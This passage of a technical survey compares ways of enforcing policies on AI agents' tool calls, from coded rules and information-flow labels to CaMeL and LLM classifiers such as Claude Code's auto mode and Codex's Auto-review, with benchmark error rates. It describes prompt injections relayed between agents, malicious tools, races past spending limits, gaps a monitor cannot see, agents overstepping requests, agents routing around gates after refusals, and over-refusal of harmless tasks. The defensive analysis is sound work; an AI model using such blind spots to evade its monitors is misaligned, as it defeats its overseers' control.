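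Sapien also makes tasks slower. With one model on Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, and a task took 679 seconds in total, compared with 548 without a policy. That may be acceptable for a task that runs in the background. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the running time, which is harder to accept when an employee is waiting for one payment. The deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per call.

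### The same policy in three forms

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares a language model instructed to apply a policy directly with two coded versions of the same policy, one a logic program and the other ordinary code with hand-set conditions. All three received the same structured facts about the tools and the task. Each got all 20 test scenarios right, 12 with a single call and eight with several.

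They then removed parts of the policy from the instructions and the code, and left the facts unchanged:

| Version | Correct, of 20 | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, full policy | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without the explicit rules | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Code without the rules on combined actions | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Code simplified further | 12 | 2 | 6 |

In this test, the policy's completeness mattered more than its implementation. Without explicit rules, the language model mostly erred by blocking permitted actions, while the incomplete code mostly let forbidden ones through. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. They also didn't test the logic program with rules missing, so there is no evidence that it would have done any better.

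The three versions differ more in how much work they take to run and check. The language model needed about 2,700 input tokens per decision, and its answer could change from one run to the next. The logic program took almost no time, gave the same answer each time, and recorded which rule had produced it, though Ravindran and Deochake point out that a deterministic policy can still be wrong. Somebody also had to define the program's vocabulary, rules and exceptions first.

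### Rules that don't match their author's intention

Under the company's rules, the $9,400 payment to a new account matches only the permit rule. The accountant who proposed the $10,000 limit wanted a person to look at suspicious payments, but the rule covers only large ones.

Rules can also be too strict. One of the household robot's safety guidelines prohibited pouring liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results. OpenAI's o1 turned this into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. But the same model's rules against deleting important system files were too narrow, covering only the files named in its examples. Sapien's policy writer once required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, when the database listed it as "London Luxury".

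Some requests are too vague to translate into a correct policy. If a user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect the ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

Software can't find most of these errors by examining the rules. Progent's solver can prove that one policy is broader than another, and Amazon's checks can find a rule that would never permit anything, but neither can check whether a rule does what its author wanted. It is more useful to have people review concrete cases. The accountant may not notice what is missing from `amount > 10000`, but she would probably object if she saw a list of last month's payments that the rule would have let through. Someone other than the rule's author should choose some of the cases,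 since the author is likely to test only what the rule already covers.

### What the engine can't tell about a call

A rule applies to the description of a call, which may be a poor guide to the call's effect. For a tool such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`, the arguments contain nearly everything needed to apply a rule. For `run_python(source)`, the only argument is a program, so applying a rule would require working out what the program does. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem in their Toolathlon tests by denying every agent, including those without a policy, the tool that runs Python. Their results therefore apply to agents with narrow tools and may not apply to coding agents, which usually have a shell.

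Even for a narrow tool, a rule can be wrong if its writer misunderstands the tool's parameters. If the payment service counts in cents, a `10000` in the rule means $100, and the manager will have to approve many more payments than intended. If the service accepts other currencies, a payment of 9,400 British pounds passes a limit meant for dollars. In one AgentDojo case, Sapien's policy writer got a parameter's name wrong, so the rule restricted an argument that didn't exist and left the real one unrestricted.

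A tool's developer may also hide what it does. Ravindran and Deochake collected 16 tools, of which eight were malicious versions of real ones. The malicious versions kept the original descriptions and functions but did something extra, such as copying database records to an outside server. The researchers then asked whether each tool should be admitted at all, and gave the logic program more evidence at each stage:

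| Evidence about the tool | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls and effects seen in a trial run | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 |

With only the descriptions, the program did no better than random guessing. The trial run helped most because it showed what each tool did. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in harmless ones, such as a terminal controller that can run other programs and capture the screen. The engine evaluated its rules correctly at every stage, and only the facts changed. With 16 tools, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

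### Limits that disappear in translation

A correct rule with accurate facts can still fail if part of it is lost before it reaches the component that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the structured policy correctly allowed the agent to send only one summary, and only to Alice, but the general credential to send mail included neither limit.

Zhou and Zhang state what a faithful translation requires. Every effect that the implementation permits must be one that the approved policy permits:

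$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \llbracket P \rrbracket$$

$P$ is the approved policy, and $\llbracket P \rrbracket$ is the set of effects it permits. $M(P)$ is everything the system uses to enforce the policy, including credentials and checks, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is the set of effects possible under those controls. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms. For example, a message to a particular address becomes "mail to Bob".

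In the payment example, $P$ is the manager's approval of $12,400 to supplier 118 at the account she saw. Suppose the company enforces $P$ with a bank token that permits payments up to $15,000. The token also permits many other payments, such as $14,000 to supplier 204. Since $\llbracket P \rrbracket$ contains only the approved payment, the condition fails even if the agent pays exactly what the manager approved. A log with no violations therefore doesn't prove that the token enforced the approval's limits.

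The condition has the same form as Progent's test for an expansion, but Progent compares two policies in the same language, while Zhou and Zhang compare a policy with what the whole system can do, which is much harder. According to Zhou and Zhang, software can make this comparison if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a sufficiently simple logic, if $\alpha$ never leaves out a resource that a call might touch, and if there is no way around the checks. Few companies could show that an agent with a shell meets all three requirements.

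Even a system that blocks every payment satisfies the condition, so the company still has to test whether legitimate payments go through. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the manager approved the right thing. If a fraudster supplied the new account and she approved it, a system that pays that account is still carrying out her decision.

To make the comparison practical, Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list what a tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A decision point could compare the contract with the approved policy before allowing a call. The check may block useful work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce, and it may miss a violation if the contract omits an effect the tool can produce. Someone also has to update the contract when the tool changes. For example, if a payment tool starts sending each invoice to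 an outside fraud-detection service, its name and arguments stay the same, so the company's three rules would produce the same decisions as before.

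## How can earlier steps count in the decision?

Each of the company's three rules examines one payment at a time. Suppose the company also lets the accounts agent pay no more than $10,000 a day without consent, and the agent proposes three payments of $4,000. Each is under the limit, but the third brings the day's total to $12,000. A similar problem arises when an agent reads a confidential salary file and then emails a supplier. Each action is allowed by itself, but after reading the file the agent could put the salaries in the email. To catch such cases, the decision point needs a record of what the agent has already done or of where the data in the call came from.

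### Scoring a path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write a policy as a function that takes the agent's history into account:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

- $A$ is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- $P_i = (s_1, \dots, s_i)$ is the path so far, with each step's type, input and output.
- $s^*$ is the proposed step. It has a type and an input but no output, because it hasn't run.
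- $\Sigma$ is the shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.
- $j$ is the policy's number, and the result is the probability that running $s^*$ would violate that policy.

Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores $P_i$ and $\Sigma$ and returns only 0 or 1.

One of their policies covers leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity, up to some ceiling. If the proposed step sends data outside the company, the score is the highest sensitivity the agent has touched so far, divided by the ceiling. For any other step, the score is 0. With a ceiling of 5, a short run might look like this:

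| Proposed step | Highest sensitivity so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read a price list (sensitivity 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Email the supplier | 1 | 0.2 |
| Read the salary file (sensitivity 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Email the supplier again | 4 | 0.8 |

The two emails could be identical, and the second would still score higher because of what the agent read in between.

The policy engine then combines the scores of all the policies:

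$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose a second policy limits the length of a run, with a score that rises evenly to 1 at 20 steps. The second email comes after three completed steps, so its score under this policy is 0.15, and its combined score is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.83$. The first email's combined score is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.24$. If the company allows anything below 0.3, holds anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and denies the rest, the first email goes out and the second waits for a person.

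The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if violations of different policies are independent, and violations of policies about the same data rarely are. Low scores also add up. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, so the engine would hold the call even though every policy gave it a low score. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the more basic one that nobody has checked whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a violation. The paper has no experiments. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the engine and treats the scores as measures of severity.

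The leak policy is also crude because it tracks which files the agent has opened, not whether their contents are in the email. Once the agent has read the salary file, every outside email for the rest of the task scores at least 0.8, even one that only confirms a delivery date.

Any policy based on history also needs a rule for calls with unclear outcomes. In *APPA* (2026), a tool call's effects are added to the history only after the tool reports success, so a call that fails or times out adds nothing. This is cautious for a rule such as "send only after an approval", because an unconfirmed approval doesn't count. But it is risky for a rule such as "pay only if there is no earlier payment of this invoice". If the first payment timed out but reached the bank, the history would not contain it, and the rule would permit a second payment.

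### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries that label along as the agent uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that uses two kinds of label. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it.

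When the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new data gets the combination, or *join*, of their labels:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

When a result is based on two inputs, the integrity rule makes it untrusted if either input is untrusted. The confidentiality rule lets only people who may read both inputs read the result. Suppose only the finance director and the personnel manager may read the salary file, and only the finance director, the employee and the supplier may read a delivery note. Then only the finance director may read a text based on both.

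Before each tool call, Fides checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two main policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the arguments are trusted. The second permits sending data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The second policy would stop an email that drew on the salary file from going to the supplier.

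The first policy would stop the fraud with the new bank details:

1. The agent reads an email with a new account number for supplier 118. Software around the mail tool labels the text untrusted.
2. The agent proposes a payment and uses that number as the account. The argument keeps the label.
3. Fides finds an untrusted argument in a consequential call and refuses it, although the amount is small and the credential is valid.

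An account number from the supplier register would have a trusted label, but the policy could still block the payment. A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody can tell exactly which parts influenced its answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After the agent reads one outside email, everything it writes is therefore treated as untrusted, including a payment to the correct account. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

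Fides reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would make the conversation untrusted, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs a summary, it can call a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and put the answer in a new variable. The main model can also open the variable, but then the conversation becomes untrusted.

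Some tasks need only a small piece of information from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data because such an answer is too short to contain a planted instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can still do harm. If the question is "is this draft approved for external release?", a false "yes" sends confidential data out of the company. Even a yes-or-no answer to that question has to come from someone with the authority to approve the release.

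Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against Fides with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. The last result is partly due to the labelling, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to guess which fields an attacker can reach.

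The checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, so Fides refuses the payment the user wanted. Fides would still refuse these payments with a better model, but a better model does help with tasks that fail because the model handles variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

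### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), fixes the agent's steps in advance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a planning model reads only the user's request and trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, and writes the task as a Python program. As in Fides, a second model, which has no tools, handles the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before each tool call.

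For an invoice, the program might find the document, have the second model extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier register, and pay. An instruction in the invoice to make another payment can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. The instruction could still lead the second model to extract the wrong amount. To stop that, the company would need a policy on where the amount may come from.

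CaMeL differs from Fides mainly in being less flexible. In CaMeL, outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. The model in Fides can open a variable and change its plan, though it then has fewer tools available.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each ran CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database also contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs, but the orchestrator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its written instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole text as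 coming from its user and added the email to its program, so the agent sent the data to the outside address.

The subagent that receives "Pay this supplier" from an orchestrator has the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to another agent into an instruction and a set of variables, and the planning model reads only the instruction. The interpreter refuses any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

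The tests of both versions used a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks for each model. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
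| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resemble a well-known security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version.

The older models gained the most protection, but their task completion also fell the most. Their programs often failed because a tool returned something the planning model had not expected. GPT-5.5's task completion fell by 20.6 percentage points under multi-CaMeL, with no measurable gain in protection because no attack had succeeded against it without that defence. GPT-5.5 may still need such protection, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt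 got past every frontier model tested. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the figures include only the losses caused by a fixed plan. Policies would cause further refusals.

### Counting approvals as a cost

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to flow control. An agent without flow control often has to ask a person before every consequential action, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3%, the agent with labels and checks added completed 35.5%, and Fides completed 50.1%.

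The paper's own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It uses Fides's checks but tells the model what the labels and policies are, so the model can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

The user has to read the whole email carefully, though, because an endorsement would also cover an eleventh job that an attacker had added. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether users would do this. It assumed that a person would approve the blocked calls in successful harmless runs and stop the ones that came from an attack.

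### Two subagents and one limit

A daily limit seems simpler than tracking data, since the gate only has to add up payments. But it can fail if two subagents pay at the same time. Suppose the company has already paid $4,000 today, and subagents A and B each propose another $4,000:

1. The gate checks A's payment. The total so far is $4,000, so the new total would be $8,000, and the gate allows it.
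2. Before A's payment appears in the total, the gate checks B's. It finds the same $4,000 and allows that payment too.
3. Both payments go out, and the day's total is $12,000.

A single agent that proposed both payments in one batch would cause the same problem in *Agentao*.

Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the limit before each action. Let $L$ be the limit, $S$ the amount already paid, $R$ the amount reserved for payments in progress, and $x$ the new payment. The gate allows the payment only if

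$$S + R + x \le L$$

and, if so, adds $x$ to $R$. The check and the reservation must be one indivisible step, so that no other check can read the total between them. A's payment then passes and reserves $4,000. B's would bring the sum to $12,000, so the gate holds it. When the bank confirms A's payment, the gate moves the amount from $R$ to $S$. If the bank rejects it, the gate releases the reservation.

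If the request times out, the gate should keep the reservation until the outcome is known, because the payment may have gone through. A retry should have the same identifier as the original so that the bank can recognize it as a duplicate. Ordinary software can easily reuse the identifier, but an agent may respond to a timeout by trying something different. For example, it might split A's payment into two of $2,000, which the bank would treat as new payments. With $4,000 paid and $4,000 still reserved, the first would bring the total to exactly $10,000, so the gate would allow it. The gate would hold only the second, and the supplier might already have received $2,000 too much.

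The company could avoid coordination by giving each subagent a fixed share, such as $5,000. Their total spending could then never exceed $10,000, but subagent A couldn't make a $6,000 payment even if B had spent nothing.

A shared total also has to be up to date wherever the gate reads it. Kyvvu's engine lets copies of the shared state disagree briefly. Kaptein and colleagues consider this good enough to stop most agents from crossing an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders, but say it may miss violations when many agents act at once. A spending limit needs stricter consistency because a one-second delay can let two payments pass the same check.

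### What a gate can enforce in principle

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's actions and halt the program before a forbidden one. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma$ is a run outside it, then

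$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ actions of the run, and $\tau$ is any continuation. Every bad run therefore has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. "Never email an outsider after reading the salary file" and the $10,000 limit are both safety properties. In both cases the monitor can stop the run just before that point.

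"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it later, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should step in, and halting the agent wouldn't get the invoice paid. A 30-day deadline would create a definite moment of violation, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor halted the agent.

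Schneider's result also rules out complete control of information flow. To find out whether the salaries influenced an email, one would have to compare this run with one in which the salaries were different, and a monitor observes only one run. Costa and colleagues therefore claim a weaker guarantee for Fides, that it stops the agent from copying secret data into a public message. An observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget is above $50,000, any email to the supplier reveals that the budget is above that amount. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret.

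Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with finding a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false, then changes it to true if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, `urgent` keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) also let the monitor *suppress* an action while the program continues, or *insert* an action of its own. They required that the resulting run always satisfy the policy and that acceptable runs keep the same effect. With both powers, a monitor can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

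Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A payment without an entry is not yet a violation, because the entry may still come. When the payment comes up, a monitor that can only halt the agent must either let it through and risk that the entry never follows, or stop a run that might have been fine. A monitor with both powers can hold the payment, wait for the entry, and then release the two together.

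An agent gate's outcomes correspond to these powers:

| Gate's action | Monitor's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | Halt | The agent stops before the third $4,000 payment, with its other work unfinished |
| Deny one call | Suppress | The third payment doesn't go out, and the agent continues with other invoices |
| Hold, then release | Suppress, then insert the same action | The payment goes out after the manager consents |
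| Modify | Suppress, then insert a different action | The gate removes an outside recipient and sends the email |

The correspondence isn't perfect, because the program in Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's model doesn't wait for an action to return a result, but an agent usually does. If the agent won't write the ledger entry until the bank confirms the payment, and the gate won't release the payment until the entry is written, neither will happen. The gate could return a message that the payment is pending, but the agent would have to handle that sensibly. Insertion could even achieve the liveness goal if the gate paid overdue invoices itself, but the gate would then need its own access to the bank, and the company would need another check on the gate.

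### What the gate can't see

Both theoretical results assume that the monitor observes every action that matters to the policy. If two runs leave the same record at the gate, the gate has to treat them the same way, even if only one is harmful. Suppose the gate records only that the agent ran the month-end script, and some versions of the script read the salary file. A rule that treats every run as having read the file will block harmless emails afterwards, while a rule that treats no run that way will let some leaks through. A better rule can't solve this, because the gate has no record of whether the script read the file. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running generated code in a sandbox that reports each system call as a separate step, though they say that connecting such a sandbox to a policy engine is an unsolved engineering problem.

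The record may also end too soon. An agent could save salary figures in a note on Monday and email the note in a new session on Tuesday. If the gate starts each session with an empty history and the note has lost its label, the email looks harmless. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, GAAP, that keeps its history of disclosures across tasks. A permanent history prevents this gap but makes the crude leak policy worse, because an agent that had read the salary file once would get a high score on every later outside email.

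Some relevant facts may come from outside the agent. If an employee pays a supplier $3,000 by hand, a total kept in the harness doesn't include that payment. That is fine if the $10,000 limit applies only to the agent, but a limit on the whole company's payments has to be checked against the bank's total.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan their actions to avoid the gate. But an agent can learn about a limit from the message explaining a refusal, then look for a route the gate doesn't observe.

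## How well does a language model decide?

Suppose the accounts agent proposes to pay $9,400 to supplier 118's registered account, and every written rule allows it. The decision should still depend on whether the employee wrote "Pay this supplier" or "Why hasn't this supplier been paid?", because only the first asks for a payment. Conditions on the amount or the account give the same result for both requests.

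Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A rule against deleting shared branches would block this command, but it would also block the deletion when a user explicitly asks for it. A language model can compare the request with the pending command, so several companies now use one as the decision point. The model lets some dangerous actions through and blocks some harmless ones, and the frequencies of these errors are called the miss rate and the false-block rate.

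### Three deployed designs

The table compares auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, and Google's semantic governance policies, which were still in preview in November 2026. It is based on documentation from Anthropic and Google Cloud and on OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Semantic governance policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's input | User's messages, most tool calls, the CLAUDE.md file | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | User's prompt, conversation, list of tools, company's rules |
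| When the harness or gateway consults it | When no rule settles the action, except for most reads and edits in the project | When an action needs approval, usually to leave the sandbox | For every tool call the model proposes, unless the response is streamed |
| What it should refuse | Destruction, leaks, actions beyond the request | Leaks, credential hunting, weakened security, destruction | Calls the user didn't ask for or that break a company rule |

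None of the three judges returns a "hold" verdict. Claude Code and Codex involve a person after repeated denials, but a company that wants a manager to approve the $12,400 payment still needs a separate rule.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, first as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode has three tiers, and most actions never reach the third, a separate language model called the classifier. The first tier allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and whatever the user has permitted in advance. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them with version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

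While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores any of the user's permission rules that would let an agent run almost anything without consulting the classifier, such as a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`.

The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, not by its name. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents, which are in the earlier tool call. It compares the action with more than 20 default block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user authorized. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorization, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized.

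For each action, the classifier first gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it runs again on the same input with an instruction to reason before answering, and the second answer determines whether the action is allowed. Only the final instruction differs, so the second run can reuse most of the first run's computation.

Claude Code removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because an agent can write a plausible excuse, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a web page contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but the agent's command to send the passwords is reason enough to refuse.

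Anthropic also tested the classifier on other inputs. It was worse at recognizing actions that went beyond the user's request when the input included the agent's messages and the tool results. Giving it only the tool calls led it to miss the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results also removes evidence of where a value came from. If auto mode guarded the accounts agent, the classifier would receive a payment call with an account number, but not the register entry or the fraudster's email the agent had copied it from. The labels in Fides would supply that information.

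### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real cases where the agent went beyond the user's request, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, employees' calls | Misses, real oversteps | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

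The second pass can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it lowers false blocks and raises misses. It released about 95% of the harmless calls flagged by the first pass. Among the real oversteps, it also released about 11% of those the first pass had caught:

$$\frac{0.934 - 0.83}{0.934} \approx 0.11$$

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites shared history. Sometimes the classifier relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

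The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If it means nine cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That interval doesn't account for two possible biases. Anthropic found the cases because an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so harm that nobody noticed is missing. It also tuned the first pass on the same 52 cases, which usually makes a classifier look better than it would on new ones.

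### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

How often a block is correct depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the March error rates apply.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous actions | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 9,990 harmless actions | 40 | 9,950 |

The classifier makes about 8 correct blocks, 2 misses and 40 false blocks. A developer whose agent meets a block will therefore find it mistaken about five times out of six, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

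$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

This comes to 17% here. With 100 dangerous actions among the 10,000, it would be 68% for the same classifier.

In the same example, the first pass alone would have produced about 849 false blocks and let 0.7 dangerous actions through. Adding the second pass removes 809 false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if one missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 false blocks. A false block usually just makes the agent retry once, so the second pass makes sense when the likely damage is an hour's lost work, but probably not when the agent can delete a production database.

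### What has changed since March

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo retested it on the shared attacks and others Anthropic had never received, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

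On the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set was also 12% at first, it would have ended at about 8%:

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 0.078$$

Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% also isn't comparable with the 17%, because the 52 cases behind the 17% were mostly attempts to be helpful. In a separate experiment that also measured human testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands.

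From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan, unless a user or administrator has chosen another mode. Runs started by a script and sessions in organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode by default. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. The March error rates came from Sonnet 4.6, which was given shorter instructions and fewer facts, so they may no longer apply to the product.

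The current instructions are stricter about consent. According to Anthropic, the message "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push, because it doesn't name the branch. The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, so a line such as "never commit secrets" can influence its decisions as well as the agent's behavior. This matters because most security rules in such files have no matching permission rule. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

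One tool call can still have many effects. In a feature called Code Mode, Claude writes a program that calls several tools. The classifier judges the program once, before it runs, and doesn't judge each call separately, though deny rules can still block individual calls.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex depends more on its sandbox. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review, and a second Codex agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the design and OpenAI's tests of it. At launch in April, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. Stronger models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intent.

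The reviewer's input includes tool results and the agent's visible messages, both of which auto mode removes. The reviewer could therefore trace an account number to an email, but it could also be misled by the email or by an excuse the agent wrote. It can run read-only checks to look up missing facts, but it rarely does.

In what OpenAI calls an illustrative snapshot of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In manual mode, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. The snapshot measures interruptions but not the reviewer's accuracy, because it doesn't establish whether the 7 denied actions were dangerous or the 713 approved actions were safe.

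To test accuracy, Trębacz and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate.

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cases of an agent overstepping the request | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections, three kinds | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Harder runs from MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection figure covers running code from outside, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. For MonitoringBench, they counted a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than identifying the harmful one.

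The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests from OpenAI's own staff that a user had approved. If those users judged correctly, it wrongly denied the other 0.9%. That share can't be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4%, because the sample included only actions that needed approval.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a security guarantee. During testing, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. It also doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its purpose, which could write an innocent-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox. Mistakes inside the sandbox can escape review too. For example, an agent doesn't need approval to delete a day's unsaved work in the project folder, so the reviewer never receives the command. Users also weaken the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI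 had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox.

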